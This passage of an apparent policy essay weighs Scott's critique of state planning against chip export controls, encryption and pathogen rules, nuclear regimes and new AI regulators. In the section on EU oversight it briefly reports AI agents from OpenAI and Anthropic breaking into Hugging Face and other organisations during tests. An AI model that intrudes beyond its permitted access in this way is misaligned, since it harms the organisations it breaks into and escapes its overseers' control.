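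Chip restrictions also take time to have an effect, because companies that expect a ban buy early and chips keep working for years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. V3 caused a good deal of alarm in the United States when it appeared in December 2024, but it is better evidence of the loophole in the 2022 rules than of how well the rules that replaced them work.

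V3 is also the main evidence cited for the argument that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, and one part of that argument has direct support. The H800's weakness was its slow links, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips, using low-level code that most developers never bother to write. Engineers with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do that. BIS had specified which property of a chip mattered, and the engineers' use of practical experience to manage with less of it is a good small example of mētis working against a plan.

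The broader claim is weaker. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and V3, released 21 months later, took about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as much. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability is usually estimated to fall threefold each year, which would also bring it to about a seventh over 21 months. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by less than the headlines implied. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2025. He supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the calculation here does not rely on his figures.

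DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Even a developer that finds a way to use fewer chips can do more with extra ones, and American developers can read about the method and apply it to far larger clusters. Chinese engineers may have learned useful things from the shortage and still been left behind by it.

Export licence reviewers in Washington have little but paperwork to judge buyers by. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which visited the listed address of one approved buyer and found no staff or office equipment. Chinese corporate records connected the buyer's owners to a restricted investment firm, and two analysts thought the buyer might be a front.

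### Third countries and rented computers

Chinese companies can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia or elsewhere. American law allowed this until recently. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. Beijing's import policy made renting more attractive still by requiring most of the approved H200s to stay outside the mainland.

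The rule of 16 November 2026 closed this gap. It requires a supplier to get a licence if the supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely places for diversion.

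Law firms' advice to clients shows how far the controls reach. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later takes on a restricted customer. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers anyone for whom the direct customer trains models. If a data centre won't supply the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten also advises banks that finance data centres to review their exposure.

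The chip controls have widened as Congress's controls on cold medicine did, and for the same reason. They began with a kind of chip and now cover a service, and the ownership records of data-centre customers are the equivalent of the logbook of decongestant buyers. A data-centre operator in São Paulo who has never dealt with China has to be able to prove it. BIS did keep the rule narrow in places, by exempting the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use and by setting a threshold that small customers will not reach.

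Other governments have begun to collect similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. American pressure may not fully explain this, since the Malaysian government has its own reasons to monitor power use. Either way, the industry is becoming, in Scott's terms, legible to both the American and Malaysian governments.

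WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split within the American government over whether to issue the rule extending controls to remote access. It also notes that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because officials thought they needed new legislation. A court might still find that they did. The rule also narrowed the controls in one respect, by formally ending the system of country tiers.

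### How far the second step survives

The second step of the exemption argument fails on this record, because the chip controls changed much more than access to chips. American firms dropped lawful customers and employed fewer people, Chinese firms rebuilt their supply chains, and data centres in countries outside the dispute must now investigate their clients.

Nearly all of these changes, however, happened within a few industries and the firms that finance them. The evidence so far does not show that chip controls reorder whole economies. The controls did not force villagers to move, and most people in either country would struggle to name a way the rules had affected them. A supporter of the exemption argument could weaken its second step to claim only that a chokepoint measure leaves most people's way of life as it was, and on present evidence that would be true.

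Chip export controls are also a case of one government acting against another. China had a strong reason to build its own chip supply because the restriction was meant to keep it behind. That reason would be much weaker if China had agreed to a limit that bound both countries, as the MIRI draft proposes. Companies and individuals would still want to evade the limit, so checks on data-centre customers would probably still be needed.

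Of the three things people could mean when they say that Scott's critique applies, the record of chip export controls gives no support to the prediction of disaster and some support to the prediction of failure. Engineers or traders quickly found a gap in each version of the rules. But China has had fewer advanced chips than its companies wanted, which was the immediate aim, and two of the largest retreats from the controls happened because American politicians changed their minds.

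Scott's warning about unseen costs fits best, with one reservation. BIS regulated chips by their performance, a measure that, as Scott would expect, left out the effects on unlisted customers, laid-off employees and Beijing's willingness to buy. But many people outside the agency could see these costs and were free to say so. Farrell and Newman had described the likely reaction three years before the first rule, and Nvidia complained about lost sales throughout.

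## Effects on research communities

Nvidia could take its complaints about the chip rules to Congress and the press. Scientists who depend on a controlled thing usually have less influence, and the damage to their work is harder to measure in money. The United States has twice controlled something that a research community needed, restricting the export of encryption software in the 1990s and access to germs and toxins that a terrorist might use after 2001. Officials presented both as controls on dangerous things, not on research.

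### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history it was mainly the work of governments and armies, but in the 1970s it also became an academic subject. American intelligence agencies listened to foreign communications and did not want good encryption to spread abroad, so the State Department listed encryption software with munitions and required a licence to export it.

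In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could post an encryption program called Snuffle to an internet discussion group. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the appeal ruling in his later lawsuit, officials replied that he would need a licence for the program, his plain-English instructions and the academic paper explaining the mathematics. They dropped the requirement for the paper three years later, after he had sued.

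Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions reduce a file to a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. He thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could build an encryption system out of almost any hash function, and Snuffle showed how in fewer than four printed pages. He left out the hash function itself, so the program could not encrypt anything as it stood. The rules still applied to it, and he needed the government's permission to publish his criticism of them.

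"Export" also covered much that happened inside the United States. Posting a program on the internet counted if foreigners could reach it, and so did showing or describing it to a foreign national in an American seminar room. Other software had exemptions for published work, basic research and teaching, but encryption did not. An encryption program could leave the country without a licence as a printed listing, but not on a floppy disk. On his website, cr.yp.to, Bernstein asked readers to imagine a conversation in which the government had to clear each new line first.

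Some cryptographers began to censor themselves. Peter Junger, a law professor, testified that he had held back work for fear of breaking the rules, and Phil Zimmermann came under criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online. Firms that needed licences avoided criticising the officials who granted them. Much of this evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit, and nobody could count the papers that cryptographers decided not to write. The field was still growing, and the judges called it a "flourishing science".

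### What the courts decided

The government defended the rules on grounds close to the exemption argument. It said the rules controlled what the software did, not the ideas in it, and so did not restrict speech.

The appeal court rejected this in May 1999 by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result. Fletcher added that, insofar as the government wanted to keep secure encryption methods from foreigners, it was deliberately slowing the science of cryptography.

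Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, compared source code to a tool for building a machine and pointed out that the overwhelming majority of people who receive an encryption program want to use it, not discuss it. He was surely right about most users, but he also accepted that academics like Bernstein have to use code to explain their ideas. Controls on research tools nearly always have this problem, because officials write them with ordinary users in mind, and the same controls also apply to the few people who use the tool to think and talk about their work.

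The ruling never became settled law. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the rehearing never took place.

The US government relaxed its encryption export rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone publish encryption source code online after e-mailing its address to officials, and then help foreigners who were working with it. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments generally still needed a licence, and exports to a few embargoed countries remained banned.

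Bernstein continued his case because some restrictions remained. At an October 2002 hearing, a government lawyer promised that officials did not want researchers at conferences "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". According to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), the judge relied on such promises when she dismissed the case, and told him he could come back if anyone threatened to enforce the rules against him. Brockmeier (2003), in *Bernstein wins, sort of*, called the outcome a partial victory, since the regulations remained in place.

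The longest-lasting harm fell on ordinary web users. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell only weakened encryption abroad, so engineers wrote a weak "export" option into the standards that web browsers and websites used to communicate. The need for it mostly ended in 2000, but many websites kept accepting it to support old software. In 2015 security researchers found that an attacker could trick a modern browser and website into falling back on the weak option. Threatpost counted three faults of this kind within 364 days, starting that March. One of them affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

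Adrian, who had helped to find that fault, argued in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the export rules had weakened the standards so badly that they harmed people who used modern encryption. Website operators deserve some of the blame, since they had fifteen years to switch the old option off. But as with the chip rules, repealing the encryption rules did not undo their effects.

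### Anthrax, Ebola and the select-agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a scientific supplier. No law forbade him to own them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The next year Congress passed a law that led to a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that pose a severe threat to public health. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving anything on the list.

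Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes what happened next. He co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he reports the complaints against them fairly. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the American mail killed five people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that stored anthrax but hadn't sent any to others didn't have to register.

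Congress closed that gap in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories had to register everything on the list that they possessed. Scientists who wanted access had to give their fingerprints and pass a security check, and the law barred several groups, including people with serious convictions and most citizens of countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism. By the end of 2012 officials had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 institutions. They later required laboratories working with the 13 most dangerous agents to assess staff continually and train them every year to report suspicious behaviour. Controls that began with parcels had expanded to include colleagues monitoring each other, much as the cold-medicine rules had expanded.

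*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the first American laws after the attacks covered how germs were stored, moved and handled, and who could have them. These laws did not dictate what microbiologists studied.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how these laws affected science. They collected papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, leaving out those that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. They counted papers, authors and institutions, traced who wrote with whom, and divided the number of papers by government research funding. They also interviewed scientists to check whether the numbers matched their experience.

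The number of papers on both select agents rose after 2002, because funding rose enormously. The number of papers per million dollars fell:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The claim that the laws made research two to five times more expensive is based on these figures. But *Klebsiella* research became more expensive too. If the same general rise applied to all three pathogens, the remaining increase was a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

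Even that is probably too much to blame on the rules. Morse points out that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities putting more of their salaries onto grants. The surge in money is also a problem, because a field that suddenly receives far more money tends to get less from each extra dollar, and some of the money goes into buildings and training that produce papers only years later. Anthrax, which had been in the news since the letters, shows the bigger fall, as this explanation would predict. Dias and colleagues have good evidence that select-agent research became less efficient, but only suggestive evidence of how much the rules contributed.

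CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that more organisations took part in the research than before, and that the US Army's laboratories worked with outsiders more often. New scientists came into research on the live germs, though many didn't stay. Critics had expected scientists to leave the field and a few well-equipped institutions to become its gatekeepers, but the paper reports that neither happened.

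Cooperation with foreigners grew in Ebola research but shrank in one part of anthrax research, the work that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The rules affected that work least. Similarly, American chip suppliers dropped Chinese customers whom no rule had named. In both cases, people seem to have avoided more than the law required instead of working out exactly what it prohibited.

### Favours between laboratories

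Much of the practical knowledge that Scott called mētis passes between laboratory scientists through small favours. A virologist sends a colleague a sample, a student posts some half-finished code and gets a correction from abroad, or a visitor learns a technique by watching someone do it. Hardly anyone records these exchanges, and each is worth only a little effort. Even a control on the material that forbids none of them adds a form, a delay and a risk of prosecution, which make many of them no longer worth the trouble.

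Interviews with microbiologists fit this description well. In 2010, Grant interviewed Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. She had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from the German institute that had examined an American soldier killed by the virus. Clearance to enter a high-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998, but by 2010 new staff waited six to nine months. Other scientists had to report exact volumes when they moved a few drops from one container to another. Some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them, although Morse says nobody knows how many did, or how many collections would have closed anyway for lack of money.

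In a survey from 2004 and 2005, just over a fifth of select-agent researchers said that the rules affected their ability to collaborate. That is a real burden, but most did not report one. Dias and colleagues could count only partnerships that led to a joint paper, and those mostly increased. Their publication data could not show whether scientists asked each other for fewer favours. Scott's mechanism is therefore plausible in these laboratories, but the best data on them cannot test it. In any case, "dissolve" would be too strong, since the scientists describe exchange that had become slow and formal but had not stopped.

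The fear had some basis. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed.

### Communities that ought to change

Research communities have adapted to many rules that once seemed intrusive. In 1972 the press revealed that American government doctors had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for forty years to study the disease. Two years later Congress required review boards for federally funded research on human subjects. The law was meant to change how scientists behaved, and few people now think medical research would be better without it. Scientists complain about the paperwork, sometimes with good reason, but they continue their research.

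The select-agent rules have similar support among the people they burden. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Imperiale and Casadevall (2011), in *Bioterrorism*, called American oversight of the life sciences "functional and robust". Casadevall's assessment carries more weight because he had earlier warned that the select-agent rules could hinder the research that protects people from epidemics.

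Part of the explanation is that scientists helped to write the rules. Before the first version took effect, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments, and officials adopted many of their suggestions. The regulation also incorporated a safety manual that laboratories were already using. When researchers later objected that officials were treating relatively mild germs like the most lethal ones, the government created the separate category for the worst 13. This is roughly what Scott wanted planners to do, whereas the encryption officials did little of it until a court ruled against them.

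Another, more direct answer to Scott is that a community that produces something dangerous has no special claim to go on working as it did. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory, so a rule that left such laboratories' habits alone would have missed the most likely source of danger. It is harder to establish whether the rules made anyone safer. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but thefts were already rare, and a trained person can still isolate many of the listed germs from nature.

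Even so, governments can protect the public in other ways. Since 1900, Germany has required scientists to hold a licence to work with dangerous pathogens. It passed no new biosecurity law in response to the attacks of 2001, because it treated bioterrorism mainly as a public health matter. Keith, who studied how the new American laws affected campuses, objected that some of them replaced the judgement of universities with that of the police.

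### AI researchers

Chip controls have so far had little effect on the computing power of American universities, which had fallen behind companies for lack of money before the first rule appeared. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's largest models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. A global cap on compute would affect universities more. Princeton announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 H100 chips for academic work on language models. The MIRI draft would require that cluster to be in a monitored facility, because it exceeds the 16 chips the draft allows anyone to have without monitoring. The draft would also limit some research directly.

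American controls have affected Chinese universities more sharply. In 2020 the Harbin Institute of Technology lost access to MATLAB, a program engineers around the world use for calculation, after the Commerce Department put the institute on its restricted list. The listing concerned military research, but the loss also affected students with ordinary coursework. Measuring the effect of the later chip rules on Chinese science would be difficult for the same reason as in the anthrax study, because Beijing was increasing its spending on AI at the same time.

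American export law still treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, as it did at the time of Bernstein's case. When the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it exempted this kind of sharing from the new licence requirements. If officials withdrew that exemption, companies that design AI chips would need licences to discuss controlled technology with some of their own Chinese staff.

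People may also leave because they feel unwelcome. In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 61 per cent of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities had thought of leaving the country. They were reacting mainly to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign from 2018 to 2022 that prosecuted several academics, not to chip controls. Scientists who think of leaving may still stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. Those researchers were already established, so the figure is weak evidence about students who decided never to come.

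The closest parallel to Bernstein's case is the argument over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run, examine and alter them. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model rely on these to study how such systems work. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have exempted open-weight models from its licensing rules. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology from China. Critics said it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime, but it did not become law, so claims about its effect on research are still predictions.

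The prediction is reasonable, since most people would use an open model as a product while a few scientists need to study it, as Judge Nelson said of encryption code. The case for restricting models is stronger, though, because strong encryption mostly protects its users, while a published model that could help someone build a weapon would stay in circulation permanently, and users can often train away its safeguards. A government could copy the later select-agent rules and restrict only the few most capable models. Most academic work would continue on smaller ones, but outside researchers could then check the most dangerous systems only with permission from the companies that built them.

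## Effects on states and the relations between them

A government that restricts the most capable AI models needs officials to decide which models to restrict, issue permits and catch violators. Those officials and their powers may outlast the danger. Other governments may also need its permission to get things they used to buy without it.

*The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, is the best-known study of a technical scheme that expanded a state's power. It describes a livestock project in Lesotho, a country surrounded by South Africa.

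### A livestock project in Lesotho

More than 60 per cent of the young men in the area of the World Bank's project in Lesotho worked in South African mines, and men from Lesotho had been doing so for over a century. Yet in 1975 the Bank described Lesotho as a country of subsistence farmers whom the modern economy had hardly touched. Freund (1990), in *The Ironies of Development*, a review of James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine*, puts farming at roughly 6 per cent of national output. The Bank's experts noticed that families kept large herds of underfed cattle and rarely sold any, even when money was short, and concluded that the families lacked a good market. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous reader's essay, the villagers Ferguson met knew where the market was and followed its prices almost daily. They kept cattle to pay bridewealth and as savings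 for when they could no longer mine.

The Thaba-Tseka project, which Canada, Britain and the World Bank helped to fund, set out to turn these people into commercial stock farmers. Ludewig's *Reading Notes* on the book mention a plan for eight blocks of 4,000 hectares each, but the project had no legal power to limit herds or keep anyone off the land. *Practicing "Development"*, a collection of passages from the book, describes a grazing association that fenced 1,500 hectares in 1979. A Canadian evaluation called it an outstanding achievement. By the end of the next year people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office. Villagers also uprooted the project's saplings, and somebody drove its breeding ponies off a cliff. The government had taken some of the best fields for the trees and ponies without paying for the land, but officials blamed ignorance or laziness.

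The project did strengthen the government's hold on the area around Thaba-Tseka, where the ruling party had many opponents. The party had refused to leave office after losing the 1970 election. The project hired hundreds of labourers through village committees that were really branches of the party. When Ferguson asked the project's coordinator about this in 1983, he said he had never heard of the connection and that the project couldn't risk getting involved in politics. New roads brought in cheaper goods and made the area easier to tax and police. The government also used the project to set up a new district administration, whose capital doubled as a military base. It dropped a plan to give local people more say.

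Ferguson argues that a technical description hid the politics. Donors who thought they were improving pasture had no reason to ask whom the roads and committees would strengthen. In a 2013 interview with the journal *Humanity*, he distinguished his account from Scott's. Lesotho's government never became able to see and direct its people, and it controlled very little. It gained more offices, staff and procedures that people had to go through, which he called "swarming" state power.

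Freund thought the general theory fruitful but "somewhat unproven", and he was right to be cautious, because one project can't show that technical schemes usually increase state power, and Lesotho's rulers had motives that a more accountable government might lack. But the case does show that a scheme can miss its goal and still extend a government's reach. A chip control could therefore fail to slow AI and still have a large effect on the state that imposed it.

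### Secrecy by default

Nuclear technology has a much longer record. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect the social, economic and political structures of the day. The Act itself changed some of those structures by transferring control of the whole field from the Army to a five-member civilian commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* identifies it as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

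Congress had not started with that aim. Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how a section of the bill called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured releasing as much as possible, was replaced by one called "Control of Information". The new section defined "restricted data" to include all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them. Lawyers later called such data "born secret", because it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if no official had seen it.

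In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

The secrecy also applied to allies. British scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue cooperating afterwards, but the 1946 Act ended this. In January 1947 British ministers decided to make a bomb of their own, which they tested in 1952. They might well have wanted one anyway for prestige, but the Act removed the option of relying on American work, much as the chip controls weakened the case in China for relying on Nvidia.

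Congress has since undone much of the Act. It let private companies into the industry in 1954, resumed sharing weapons information with Britain in 1958 and abolished the commission in 1974, but it kept the category of restricted data. The *U.S. Code* still requires officials to keep reviewing which restricted data they could publish without undue risk, so the data is presumed secret until someone makes a case for releasing it. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain AI research would create a similar category, and the nuclear precedent suggests that this category might outlast the agency in charge of it.

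### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, wrote a ranking of countries into international law. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

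The ranking is very hard to change from inside the treaty, because any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. Governments that dislike it have stayed out or left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Jaswant Singh, an Indian politician who later became foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India tested five devices. In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology although it was still outside the treaty, largely because the United States wanted them to. India's position improved because it had become too important to exclude, which few other countries could achieve.

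In Iraq, the inspectors discovered the limits of checking only what a government declares. Iraq had joined the treaty, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that thousands of Iraqis had been working on a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

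The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. Inspections thus expanded from counting nuclear material to examining a country's industry and research, much as the MIRI draft would extend its checks from chips to research.

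Unlike the American rules on cold medicine, this control expanded only where governments agreed to it. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Brazil has long declined to accept it, partly to protect the design of its centrifuges, which it can do because the treaty does not require members to accept the newer inspections.

### What the nuclear regime achieved

The case for accepting all this is that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine do. If Kennedy's range were a fair guess at what would have happened without controls, the controls would have kept between six and sixteen countries from getting the bomb.

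That probably gives the treaty too much credit. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to, such as the cost or an American promise to defend them. The United States used that promise to press South Korea and Taiwan into giving up their weapons programmes, so their decisions owed as much to American power as to the treaty.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these influences in a 2016 paper, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Countries with no interest in a bomb are the most likely to sign a promise not to build one, so Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated each government's general inclination to join treaties and adjusted for it. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fewer than two dozen countries have ever seriously tried to build one, so the estimate rests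 on a few cases. But the finding fits the history, and it is reasonable to credit the regime with preventing at least a handful of nuclear arsenals.

Nuclear controls have led to inspections, secrecy and a ranking of states, but most governments evidently consider the benefit worth these changes. The nuclear record is relevant to AI because it shows that a control can reorganise relations between states and still be a good idea.

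### New offices for AI

The European Commission has gained the most new formal power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office handles supervision.

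Its first serious test concerned events of the previous month. During a security evaluation in July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. The companies reported these incidents to the AI Office, as they are required to do. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that her officials lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

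So the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and which had affected Europe. It received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The legal dispute will probably be about research, because the AI Act exempts some research and development before a product's release but also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. If the Commission relies on that requirement here, it will supervise the companies' internal testing as well.

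Other bodies now operate alongside the AI Office, which has also taken on more work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the heads of a separate board and a scientific panel appeared at a November meeting of the Act's advisory forum. On 2 December a ban took effect on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the AI Office enforces it jointly with national authorities. Few people would object to the ban, but it is unrelated to the dangers of frontier AI.

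Ferguson's description of a state with more procedures but no overall control fits the AI Office rather well so far, but his charge of hidden politics fits it badly. European legislators debated these powers in public and voted for them, so the new capacity was the law's aim, not a side effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities about breaches of the new ban or go to court themselves. Villagers in Thaba-Tseka had no similar recourse, and their only effective response was to cut down the fence.

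Even a modest agreement between rival states may require new offices. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Their statements, compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were worth a warning, and each would probably need technical staff to handle them. The channel would thus give Washington a reason to monitor American laboratories.

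This had not gone far by the end of 2026. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement identified who would staff the channel. Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the American account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have published an account of a working session by early December.

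Administrative capacity is easiest to remove when it is new. President Trump ended the American reporting threshold by revoking an executive order, before the government had built much of an office to administer it. The European Commission's powers are set by statute, so removing them would require a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can reduce or cancel it. They can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, and ask the US government for help. Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

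### Power for whoever holds the chokepoint

The European Commission can exclude a company only from Europe, whereas the American government can stop a data centre in another country from getting the chips it runs on, because American law still applies to the chips abroad. New rules have tended to concentrate this power.

BIS issued the November 2026 rule on rented computing, but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the agency to adopt it (BIS 2026). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the agency now holds that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it banned shipments "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Companies that relied on its earlier advice to the contrary could have broken the law without knowing it, and BIS would have a good deal of discretion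 over which of them to pursue.

Courts are a weaker check on export controls in the United States than in Europe. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which Americans challenge government agencies. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Bernstein did over encryption, but it can't bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary. Supporters of the exemption reply that these decisions often rely on secret intelligence and that chips could be shipped abroad during a slow court case. Both arguments have some force, and both were also used to justify secrecy in 1946.

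Congress can take back this power by changing the law. Otherwise the main limit is that other governments control chokepoints too. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have authority over ASML and TSMC, so Washington needs their cooperation to control the most advanced chips. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers use. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was to expire at the end of the month. As Farrell and Newman predicted, every use of the power also gives rivals a reason to replace what they buy from America. The concentration of power may therefore not last.

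### Ranks among states

In January 2025 the Biden administration came close to creating, by itself, something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of countries into classes, but with three classes instead of two. The AI Diffusion Framework let the United States and 18 allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions and denied them to about twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, went into a middle tier. Each could generally import chips with the combined power of up to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A country could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and small orders did not count towards it. The largest American cloud companies could build freely in the middle tier under a special authorisation, but had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

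The ranking offended friendly countries. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India were all in the middle tier, and the EU was split, with ten member states in the top tier and seventeen below it. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, and Nvidia also objected. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by making them second-tier.

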